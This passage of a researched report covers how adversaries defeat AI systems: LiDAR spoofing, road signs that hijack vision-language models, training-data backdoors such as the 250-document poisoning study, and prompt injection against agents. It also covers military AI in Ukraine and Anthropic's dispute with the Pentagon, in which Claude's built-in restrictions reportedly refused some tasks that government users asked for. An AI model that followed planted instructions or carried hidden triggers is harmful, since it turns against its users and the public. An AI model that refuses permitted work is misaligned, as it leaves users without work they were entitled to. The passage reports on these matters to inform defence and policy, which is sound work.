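|---|---|---|---|
| Removing real points | 8.4 m | 6.1 m | 4.2 m |
| Adding false points | 4.8 m | 4.1 m | 2.8 m |

Removing LiDAR points caused errors of more than 4.2 metres in all three programs, more than the width of a typical lane. On a local road, an error of 0.29 metres can put a car on the lane line. But the opponent had to know the route, and the robot relied on LiDAR alone, with no GNSS or inertial sensor to correct it. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, from which a vehicle can estimate its movement without sensing its surroundings.

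The follow-up, *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), removed some of these limits. It added false surfaces that moved between scans, which made the matching software repeatedly pair the wrong points. In simulated drives through feature-rich surroundings, the older method caused an error of at least three metres in 22.8% of trials and the new one in 87.2%. In an indoor experiment with a real laser and sensor, the new method succeeded nearly every time against all three programs tested, though many of these trials were repeated computer runs on the same recordings. Two of the three programs already combined LiDAR with an inertial sensor.

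The same researchers' defence uses the inertial sensor differently, to keep a separate estimate of the vehicle's speed and direction without LiDAR data. It compares this estimate with the movement that the LiDAR position implies. If the two differ by too much, the vehicle ignores its LiDAR position, continues on inertial data alone, and restarts the matching when the attack ends. This works better than combining data from the two sensors, because false LiDAR points can distort a combined estimate but not the separate one.

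In simulation, 96% of the defence's alarms were correct, and it caught 97% of the errors that spoofing caused. The 96% figure would be lower on ordinary roads, where attacks are much rarer and false alarms would make up more of the total. Because inertial estimates drift, the defence can't replace LiDAR permanently, but it gives a vehicle time to get past the laser or stop safely. Nagata and colleagues say that LiDARs with randomised pulse timing may limit the attack itself.

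### Why sensor failure rates don't multiply

Suppose a camera misses one obstacle in 1,000, and so does a LiDAR. It is tempting to multiply the two rates and conclude that both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million. The correct formula is

chance that both miss = chance that the camera misses × chance that the LiDAR misses *when the camera has missed*.

The last term equals one in 1,000 only if the failures are unrelated, and bad weather is enough to relate them. Say one obstacle in 200 appears in thick fog, where each sensor misses 10%. In clear air, each misses one in 2,000. Each sensor's overall rate is still about one in 1,000. But the fog alone produces a double miss at a rate of

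1/200 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/20,000.

The rate at which both sensors miss something is 50 times the product of their overall miss rates, even though they fail independently within the fog. When the camera misses something, the LiDAR has about a 5% chance of missing it too.

An opponent can also be a common cause of sensor failures. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack with a physical object that hides from both the camera and the LiDAR. The ordinary failure rates of the two sensors are almost no help in estimating how often this would work, because the opponent chose the object to defeat both. Other attacks corrupt only one sensor, but in a way that makes it dominate the combined result.

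Separate sensors may also depend on the same information. A car uses its estimated position to place other vehicles on the road, whichever sensor detected them. In another of the survey's experiments with recorded drives, an error of less than a metre in the car's estimated position shifted where the software placed every vehicle around it. In one case, the software wrongly predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards the car. This prediction would be wrong even if the camera and LiDAR agreed about that vehicle.

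Fusion still makes attacks much harder for most opponents, since the camera may plainly show an object that is missing from the LiDAR data. How much it helps depends on what the car does when the sensors disagree. If it brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an opponent has to fool both sensors to hide something but only one to cause a false stop. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, fooling one is enough to hide a real obstacle, while causing a false stop requires fooling both. A cautious designer would usually choose the first rule and accept more needless braking, which is also risky when another car is close behind.

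### Written signs that give orders

Vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could help vehicles handle scenes that engineers did not foresee. They also read any writing in view, so a stranger can attempt a physical version of indirect prompt injection by holding up a sign, without touching or hacking the vehicle.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, call this command hijacking. They found that a plain sign often fails. In one scene with pedestrians on a crossing, a driving system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o ignored a sign that read "Proceed" and stopped. After a small change to the sign's colours, the system chose to go. They then used an automated search to find signs that worked across many views of a scene, and tested them on new images. The table shows how often each model chose the action the attacker wanted.

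| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 2% | 82% | 33% | 51% |
| Drone choosing a landing place | 0% | 71% | 22% | 52% |
| Drone looking for a particular car | 0% | 91% | 15% | 67% |

InternVL, a smaller open model, made many of these mistakes even without the signs, so its raw figures overstate the signs' effect. Burbano and colleagues think GPT-4o was easier to mislead than InternVL on new images because it reads text better. In a closed-loop simulation, a drone choosing between two roofs always picked the clear one when there was no sign. When a sign on the cluttered roof labeled it safe, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

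They also put printed signs in front of a small robot car whose path was blocked. GPT-4o told the car to drive on in 4% of photographs without a sign, 88% with a sign on the obstacle, and 92.5% with a sign beside it. Its written reasoning mentioned the risk of a collision but treated the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe. The attackers in these tests knew the developers' instructions to the model and could try signs on it in advance, which might not be possible with a commercial vehicle.

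Telling the model to ignore all writing would be a poor solution. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sign that reads "TURN RIGHT", which might direct traffic around a roadblock, point to a car park, or lure a vehicle off a cliff. The model can't tell for certain from the image who put the sign there. A construction worker's hand-held sign has the same problem.

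Tests of seven models, mainly on image editing and household robot tasks, found that models both followed misleading written instructions and ignored helpful ones. In one comparison, GPT-4o followed 65% of the helpful instructions and 8% of the misleading ones. The newer GPT-5 followed none of the misleading instructions but only 3.7% of the helpful ones. It could read the text but mostly left it out of its plans. A self-driving car that did the same would drive past a handwritten warning that the bridge ahead is out.

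Their defence uses one model to report what the writing says, another to judge whether to follow it given the user's request and the surroundings, and a third to make the plan. With this defence, GPT-5 followed 97% of helpful instructions and still none of the misleading ones, while GPT-4o followed 99% of the helpful ones and 0.7% of the misleading ones. A DeepSeek model had the weakest result, following only 38% of helpful instructions even with the defence. The results are encouraging, but an opponent who knows about the defence could design misleading signs that the judging model would accept.

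Extra steps also take time, and an opponent may only want to cause delay. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) examines text in a scene that makes a robot's model reason for too long, without changing its instructions. A car at 30 mph covers about 13 metres every second. Waymo's design is less exposed to delay because its language-trained component only supplies hints. If a misleading sign led to a bad plan, that plan would also have to pass the layer that checks every proposed path. The published tests don't measure how often that would happen, because in those tests the language model chose the action itself.

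## Hacked software, poisoned data and planted instructions

An opponent can also break the fifth assumption without sending false sensor signals, by corrupting the model, the software around it or the text it reads. If this happens before the test, the testers measure a compromised system without knowing it.

### Where an opponent can get in

Many people handle a model before and after deployment. Its developer collects data, trains the model, adds components from other companies, sends out updates and often keeps a remote link to the machines that run it.

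| Stage | What an opponent could corrupt | How it might show |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Web pages, recordings or labels that later become training data | Clusters of odd documents, or nothing until a trigger appears |
| Training | The training code, or the ratings people give to the model's answers | A second training run that gives a noticeably different model |
| Components | Ready-made models, software libraries, chips | A file that doesn't match the supplier's original |
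| Updates | The new version, or the server that sends it | A failed signature check, or odd behaviour soon after the update |
| Remote links | The mobile connection, a phone app, a staff account | Commands in the log that nobody at the company sent |
| Use | Emails, files and web pages that the model reads | Actions the user never asked for |

Many of these checks depend on digital signatures, which let a machine confirm that a file came from the company and that nobody changed it on the way. A signature can't catch tampering that happened before the company signed. If poisoned data went into training, the company will sign the poisoned model without knowing it, and every machine will accept it.

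### Hidden triggers

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that a model trained on it misbehaves. Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which an ordinary test will probably reveal. Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, which is much harder to find because the model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger the opponent chose, such as a phrase or pattern.

An attacker could add a few hundred pictures of stop signs with a small yellow square to a training set and label them as speed-limit signs. The model would still learn to recognize ordinary stop signs from thousands of correctly labeled pictures, but it would also learn to identify a stop sign with the yellow square as a speed-limit sign. The attacker creates this weakness during training and knows what triggers it, whereas the altered signs in the previous section exploited weaknesses that attackers had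 to find in a finished model.

An ordinary test set misses this because it doesn't contain the trigger, which therefore has a *q* of zero, like any other missing input. A model that reads 99% of clean signs correctly but fails on every sign with a yellow square will score about 99% on a test without yellow squares, even if the test adds a million more clean pictures.

Testers could try to guess the trigger, but there are 26^10, or about 141 trillion, possible strings of just ten lower-case letters. Trying them all at 1,000 tests a second would take about 4,500 years.

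### The 250-document study

Earlier researchers assumed that to poison a model, an opponent had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%. Large models train on so much text that this seemed infeasible. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the fixed-share assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

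The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The larger models got proportionally more text, as is usual. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments, or tokens. The researchers wanted the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and to behave normally otherwise.

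The researchers then gave each model 300 passages, with and without the trigger, and measured how unpredictable its output became. A rise of 50 on their scale meant visibly damaged text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked on models of every size tested, and the final rise was above 200.

For the largest model, 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens out of 260 billion, or 0.00016%. If the opponent had needed to poison 0.1% of the data, as was previously assumed, that would have taken 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length. The extra clean text didn't weaken the attack, probably in part because clean documents rarely contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo what the model learned about it. Souly and colleagues also note that larger models can learn from fewer examples.

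The pattern held in other experiments, in which the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The poisoned model did about as well on standard benchmarks as an unpoisoned one. It also mostly behaved normally when given phrases that resembled the trigger, so a tester who tried a similar phrase would usually see nothing wrong.

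The study has important limits. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic notes that earlier work found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or get around safety training. Thirteen billion parameters is also small compared with leading models. Most importantly, the researchers didn't test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. When they continued training one poisoned model on clean text, the backdoor slowly weakened. The results are good evidence that the number of poisoned documents needed doesn't grow with model size over this range, but they don't show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot.

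Anthropic also argues that the attacker's main obstacle is getting any chosen page into the training set, not the number of documents needed. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer. Anthropic thinks defenders have some advantage, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned data first and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model.

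That advantage requires access to both. A city or an army that buys a finished model usually can't see what went into it. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026), officials at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, warned in February 2026 that nobody could assess deployed military AI for such weaknesses. DARPA gave BAE Systems $3.9 million to develop tools for testing ground vehicles and aircraft that could enter service within one to three years.

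### Connected cars and shared fleets

An attacker can take control of a vehicle without attacking its AI. In July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep Cherokee over the internet from miles away, while a journalist was driving it on a highway near St Louis. They got in through the entertainment system, which had a mobile connection and which a crash test would not have examined. From there they reached the internal network that carries commands to the engine and brakes. Fiat Chrysler then recalled 1.4 million vehicles.

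More recent findings have often involved carmakers' computers instead of the cars. In January 2025, researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described a flaw in a web portal for Subaru employees. It would have let them unlock, start and locate customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, and see a year of a car's past locations. Subaru fixed it within a day of their report. The flaw didn't let them steer or brake the cars, so it was much less dangerous than the Jeep hack, but it affected millions of vehicles and they didn't have to touch any of them.

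Driverless fleets share even more, since every car may run the same model, receive the same updates and rely on the same control centre. Waymo recalled 4,488 cars in November. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of being out of action on a given day, and the cars failed independently, the company would lose about one car every two days, which its staff could easily handle. If one shared flaw caused all the failures, the average would be the same, but all 4,488 cars would stop on the same day, about once every 27 years on average. The San Francisco blackout stranded Waymos by accident, but an opponent can choose when to strand them, for example during an evacuation.

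Shared software also makes repairs much faster, since a company can fix its whole fleet in days, while human drivers can't all learn from one another's mistakes that quickly. Companies can limit the risk of a bad update by sending it to a few cars first and watching for trouble. This works better against careless errors than against sabotage, since a malicious change could do nothing until a certain date. Limiting what a remote command can do also helps. If remote staff can only advise the car, as in the case of the empty bag in the road, someone who takes over their accounts still has to get a dangerous suggestion past the car's own checks. Regulators have begun to require such precautions in vehicle cybersecurity rules, which a later section covers.

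### Prompt injection in government agents

An opponent can attack a language model without access to the model or its computers by hiding instructions in a document the model reads. This is called prompt injection, and it works because the model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the document as one stream of text, and nothing reliably separates the instructions from the rest. The misleading road signs in the previous section were a physical version of this attack.

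Planted instructions may lead a chatbot that only answers questions to produce nothing worse than a bad summary. An agent can do more harm because it also takes actions. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" for this kind of attack in 2022, argued in 2025 that an agent becomes an easy way to steal data when it combines access to private information, exposure to text from strangers and some means of sending information out. A benefits office might well want an agent with all three, so that it could look up people's records, read applications from the public and write back to applicants.

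Intelligence work is harder because opponents may have written much of the material. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), and the usage policy for military customers permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence. An opponent who expects a model to read captured files could plant instructions in them. The court case contains no public evidence that anyone did.

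The weakness has been found in widely used products. In June 2025, researchers disclosed that a single email could have made Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak private information without the recipient clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

Better training makes models more resistant to planted instructions, but an opponent can try many times. If an agent ignores 99% of planted instructions and each attempt is independent, an opponent who sends 300 emails has a 95% chance that at least one works. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks, described earlier, broke most of the defences they were tested against. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that the problem may never be completely solved, and advised organisations to limit the damage a misled model can do.

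In practice this means removing at least one of Willison's three ingredients. The benefits office could deny the model that reads applications access to other people's records, or have a person approve every outgoing message. Both options make the agent less useful, and a person who approves hundreds of messages a day may stop reading them carefully.

### When the supplier is the suspected opponent

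All of these checks assume that the model's supplier is on the customer's side. The US Department of War, as the administration now calls the Defense Department, rejected that assumption in March 2026 by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

The dispute began when the department wanted its contract to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On February 24, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. It refused, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. The department's formal designation relied on two laws, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts, which reached opposite results.

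The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the government by two votes to one on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation already under way. The majority concluded that the department had good reason to doubt that Claude would work when needed. It rejected the free-speech claim because it thought the department had acted over a contract term, not Anthropic's political views. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

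On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had found unconstitutional retaliation in much the same events. One of the refusals involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version. Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. In the dispute over the military operation, an Anthropic executive had only asked a question, and Amodei had confirmed that the company didn't object. The day after the designation, the official who had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat wrote to the company that they were "very close" to a deal.

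Judge Lin also examined what Anthropic could do to a model in military use. The department had first warned that the company might shut Claude down or change it during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't see, alter or switch off a model once the department has it. The government then argued a narrower risk instead, that Anthropic might deliver a poisoned replacement.

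That risk is real in principle. The department and its contractors test each new Claude model with prompts that imitate real work, and a model with a hidden trigger could pass. Judge Lin observed that the department had never explained why its testing would be inadequate, and research on backdoors offers one possible explanation. But any supplier could plant a trigger, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models. The technical argument therefore supports stricter checks on every supplier, and singling out Anthropic requires some further reason to distrust it.

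The courts disagreed about what kind of reason is enough, partly because the laws differ. The law in the California case concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system. The law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might "manipulate" it, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that under this reading an open contract term can make a company a security risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in dissent that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion.

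There is a sensible case for looking at effects instead of motives, because soldiers relying on a model that refuses a task during a battle are no better off if the supplier meant well. Thayer, who also filed a brief for the government, criticised the California decision in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) for giving too little weight to this kind of uncertainty. But unlike a backdoor, a restriction written into a contract is something the customer knows about beforehand and can plan around or avoid by buying another product. Both sides agreed that the department was free to switch products, and Anthropic had even offered to help it do so, which makes it harder to see why the wider ban was necessary.

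On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November. Until the full court acts, the September ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain.

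## Why military settings are hard for AI

The court fight over Claude was about whether the Pentagon could trust its supplier. Even a trusted supplier would struggle to show that its AI works in war, because war can break all five assumptions behind a test score at once. For example, a drone looking for an enemy vehicle may have been trained on few pictures of that model, and snow may have changed how the ground looks. The vehicle's crew may have heard the drone and driven under trees, leaving a dummy in the open, while somebody nearby jams the satellite signal. A robotaxi may encounter any of these problems, but rarely all together, and it can usually stop.

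*Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Johnson, 2021), a paper from the US Naval Postgraduate School, compares six uses of AI on ten features, such as the time available and the consequences of a mistake. It rates self-driving cars among the harder uses because they have little time to decide and little room for error, and it rates military tactical decisions as extreme on all ten features. These ratings are one engineer's judgement, not measurements, but war seems unlikely to be the easier setting on any of the features.

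### Scarce and secret data

A robotaxi company collects thousands of pictures of cyclists just by driving around, but an army can't collect pictures of an enemy's newest vehicle that way. Johnson explains that some military data is ready to use, some existed but nobody saved it, and some has to come from simulations, exercises or war games. Exercises have a weakness as a source because the people playing the enemy behave as their own side imagines the enemy would. Military data may also be classified, and an opponent may try to corrupt it.

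A long war eventually produces its own training data. Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The data comes from the companies' own battlefield operations, social media, and collections the military has filtered for them. Developers can retrain the models quickly and run them on cheap chips. But a small dataset is missing more kinds of events than a large one.

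Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check the results. Military AI has no public equivalent of the federal crash records that let IIHS check Waymo, so the public mostly has manufacturers' claims and occasional news reports. Those claims can go far beyond what the product can do. The Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, found no public evidence that anyone had used them in combat, and Ukrainian soldiers couldn't confirm their use either.

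The best-known accuracy figures come from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video and now uses much more widely for intelligence and targeting. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that analysts in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84% of the time. Maven did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

The drop in snow is a clear case of distribution shift. The comparison with people is harder to interpret because the figures leave out false alarms. A system that labelled every object a tank would identify 100% of the tanks. The figures are also nearly three years old, and there seems to be no comparable public figure for the current version. Image recognition has improved a good deal since then, so 60% is probably too low today. Only people with access to the system can find out how much of that improvement carries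 over to snow or to deliberately hidden vehicles.

### What drones in Ukraine do for themselves

Most small attack drones in Ukraine began as remote-controlled aircraft. A pilot watched the drone's video and steered by radio, so jamming could make the drone miss. Both sides responded by adding a small onboard computer that can recognise a target and follow it without the radio link.

AI guidance for drones took a few years to become common. In 2024, when Ukraine was building nearly 2 million drones a year, it began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that the military wanted AI guidance in at least half of the drones it bought in 2025. According to Trench Art, AI guidance was first used on a large scale in short-range drones, in 2025, and then in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

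The software detects objects in the camera image, classifies them, and then tracks the one the pilot selected. By early 2025 it could typically recognise a target from about 1 km away in combat, up from 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers that kilometre in 36 seconds. ZIR, a Ukrainian company, told CSIS that its kit could hit a vehicle moving at up to 64 km/h with a precision of about 90 centimetres.

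CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that reached their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, and that units needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The two claims roughly agree, since a unit would need about seven drones per hit on average at 15% success and 1.3 at 75%. But both claims rest on interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, some of whom sell the product, and not on a controlled trial. A strike could also count as a success if it landed within a "reasonable radius" of the target.

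More importantly, these figures measure how often a drone reaches a target that a person has already chosen, so they are almost no help in judging how well it would choose targets itself.

More recent accounts suggest the guidance still works. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged that by the middle of the year Russian jamming had not kept pace with AI-guided drones, and called them immune to it. That is right for jamming the control link, but other conditions can still break a visual lock, including fog, rain, snow, darkness and dense city streets, according to the 2025 study.

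Pilots and commanders still make most of the decisions. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June that people still flew the drones manually, while neural networks recognised objects and steered the final stretch. CEPA's *Ukraine’s AI Drones Hunt the Enemy* describes one such attack near Kharkiv, in which a commander saw a vehicle on a reconnaissance drone's video and ordered a strike. The link to the attack drone was patchy, but the drone stayed locked on to the vehicle and dived. Other drones then went to confirm the hit.

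LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) mentions the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat that can work with or without a pilot. In early 2025, CSIS wrote that true autonomy was not yet present on the battlefield. A year later, Bondar concluded that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found computers powerful enough to run AI but none of the parts an operator would need to control the drones. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as next year.

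### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, the youngest a 19-year-old student. LB.ua reported that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had used AI to select its own target.

Two other outlets give the same account in more detail, Meduza's *NYT* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). Both retell one New York Times investigation, which relied on Ukrainian officials and specialists, so they don't independently confirm the account. Still, the investigators' reasons are fairly strong. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which sent any radio signals. The onboard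 computer was not encrypted, so specialists could examine its stored terrain images and the code listing the kinds of objects it had been trained to attack.

The claim that the drone "selected its own target" needs some qualification because, by this account, people chose the petrol station before launch, and the drone was supposed to choose an object there, probably a propane tank.

| Decision | Typical AI-guided drone in 2026 | The Zaporizhzhia drone, as reported |
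|---|---|---|
| Which area to attack | A person | A person |
| How to get there | A pilot, by radio | The drone, using stored terrain images |
| Which object to hit | A person | The drone |
| Steering the last stretch | The drone | The drone |
| Calling off the attack | A person, while the link works | Nobody |

The drone failed to get around a building and blew up nearby before reaching whatever target it had selected, so the immediate cause of the deaths may have been poor navigation rather than poor target recognition. The evidence is also incomplete, because reporters saw wreckage from two other drones but the article doesn't show the wreckage of the one that killed people. Code that lists target types can show what a drone was built to do without showing what it selected that day.

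The Insider quotes Bondar calling this the first documented case in which an autonomous Russian drone killed civilians. Bondar had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U in an April report. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injured rather than killed.

### Tyres, decoys and a cardboard box

An army that knows its enemy uses image recognition has a reason to change how its equipment looks. In 2023 satellite photographs showed car tyres laid across the wings of Russian bombers. Observers first guessed that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from small drones. In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained at a public event that tyres on the wings make an aircraft harder for many computer vision models to recognise from above.

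Moore's remark is the best public evidence that the trick can work, since she was in a position to know, but she gave no test results. Her remark also doesn't establish why the Russians did it or whether the tyres ever saved a bomber. A model trained on pictures of tyre-covered aircraft would probably recognise them easily.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre recounts a test that Phil Root, a DARPA official, described to him. Engineers spent six days training a detection system on US marines walking around. On the seventh day, they put it in the middle of a traffic circle and challenged eight marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and giggled the whole way, and one dressed as a fir tree.

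This anecdote about an early prototype has no published data behind it, and a current system might well catch all eight marines. It still illustrates the weakness well, because the engineers' six days of examples showed marines walking but not somersaulting. A human guard would have been suspicious of laughter coming from a box without any training. The marines also evaded the system without using mathematics or a copy of the model, which fits RAND's finding that simple methods often beat calculated ones.

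Decoys, by contrast, make a system detect something that isn't there. The CSIS study gives two different accounts of how well AI copes with them, and no error rates. In its summary, CSIS credits AI software with countering decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it later describes inflatable tanks and false artillery confounding both algorithms and human operators. Both accounts can be true, because a model that has seen many examples of one inflatable tank may pick up small differences that a tired soldier misses, but fail on a dummy of a new design. This is presumably why the study also says the models need constant updates from the battlefield.

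An enemy can make a tank-detection system's reports less reliable by building more dummy tanks, even if the system's error rates stay the same. Suppose the system flags 90% of real tanks and 30% of dummies. In an area with 10 real tanks and 30 dummies, it flags nine of each, so half of its reports are correct. If the enemy adds 60 dummies, the system flags nine real tanks and 27 dummies, so only a quarter of its reports are correct. An accuracy figure measured before the enemy added those dummies would not reflect this drop.

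### Not knowing what was hit

After a robotaxi crash, investigators can examine the car, its recordings and usually the people involved, but after a military strike the attackers may have only a video that ends at impact. The enemy controls the site and has reason to hide or exaggerate the damage.

This problem is older than AI. After its 1999 air campaign in Kosovo, NATO said its aircraft had hit 93 Serbian tanks. Newsweek reported the following year that an Air Force investigation on the ground had found only 14 destroyed.

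A December 2026 example shows how indirect the evidence of a weapon's accuracy can be. Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) describes how the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua tried to measure the accuracy of Russian guided bombs, which use satellite navigation, not AI. Its journalists counted 704 craters in a satellite image from June 2025. They found 285 outside open fields, about 1.3 times the 218 or so expected if the bombs had fallen at random. On another part of the front between May and July 2026, the number outside fields was nearly two to 3.5 times that expected by chance. The journalists concluded that the bombs had become more accurate.

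They acknowledged that they couldn't measure accuracy exactly, because they didn't know what the bombs had been aimed at. The ratio could also rise if the second area had fewer targets in open fields. The Russian air force knows its aim points and could measure accuracy better, but it still might not know whether a bomb that landed in the right place had hit anything.

Mistaken reports of past strikes can also become wrong training data. If a drone destroys an inflatable tank and someone files the video under "tank destroyed", the next model will learn to classify inflatable tanks as real ones. Sending other drones to look afterwards, as the unit near Kharkiv did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since a burnt dummy under smoke can still be hard to identify.

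### Enemies who adapt within weeks

The two sides in Ukraine constantly respond to each other. Russia's guided bombs had satellite antennas with four elements, which help the bombs resist jamming. By March 2024 some had eight, and by April 2025 some had twelve. Ukrainian intelligence says 16-element versions are now in mass production. In the crater study, accuracy fell slightly between May and July 2026, which the journalists thought might mean Ukrainian jammers were catching up again.

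Military AI systems have to keep up with new enemy weapons. Ukraine's Zvook network uses microphones to detect incoming drones and missiles and identify them by sound. When a new type appears, its developers need only about a week to record enough examples, and then they update every station remotely. Until then, a commander may not know how well the network will detect the new type.

If an enemy changes the look of its vehicles every four weeks, and the other side needs one week to collect pictures and another to retrain its model, the delay leaves the model out of date half the time. If the model finds 90% of vehicles when it is current and 50% when it isn't, it will average 70% over the four weeks, even though a test in the third week would show 90%.

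Testing takes time too. By the rule of three, a model must detect about 300 of the new vehicles without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 1% of them. Few armies could photograph and label that many in two weeks. If official approval takes longer than four weeks, every approved model will have been tested against an enemy whose appearance has since changed.

Bondar describes a Russian answer to this, Kronshtadt's Mushtra-E, which automates retraining at air bases and field units. It accepts data only from the user's own aircraft, which is a sensible precaution against poisoning. However, Kronshtadt's record is a reason to wait for evidence that it works.

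An opponent can adapt faster by studying captured equipment, a risk that robotaxi companies rarely face. Some of the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia failed to explode, and the unencrypted computer revealed what kinds of object the software was looking for. An opponent with a working copy of a drone's AI model could safely test disguises against it. CSIS notes that an enemy can copy drone hardware within weeks, but that encrypting the software makes copying the rest much slower.

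### Why human approval is only a partial remedy

The usual answer to unreliable military AI is to keep a human in the loop, so that a person must approve each attack. This helps when the person has time, independent information and a habit of disagreeing with the machine, but people often lack all three.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system over other evidence. In a 1999 experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored simulated aircraft instruments, some with the help of a computer that was usually right. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students who relied on it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no computer. Many students also followed the computer's advice when accurate instruments in front of them contradicted it.

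Experience with AI may reduce people's tendency to trust it too much. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on an aircraft identification task. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to overtrust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. However, the participants were members of the public, and they were not under fire.

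On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad, and that the Tornado's equipment for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on recognising false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet.

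Ten days later, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Scharre's earlier book *Army of None* (2018), the system had reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode and fired by itself. Unlike in the first case, where a person approved the machine's mistake, the people here did not fully realise what they had left the machine able to do without them.

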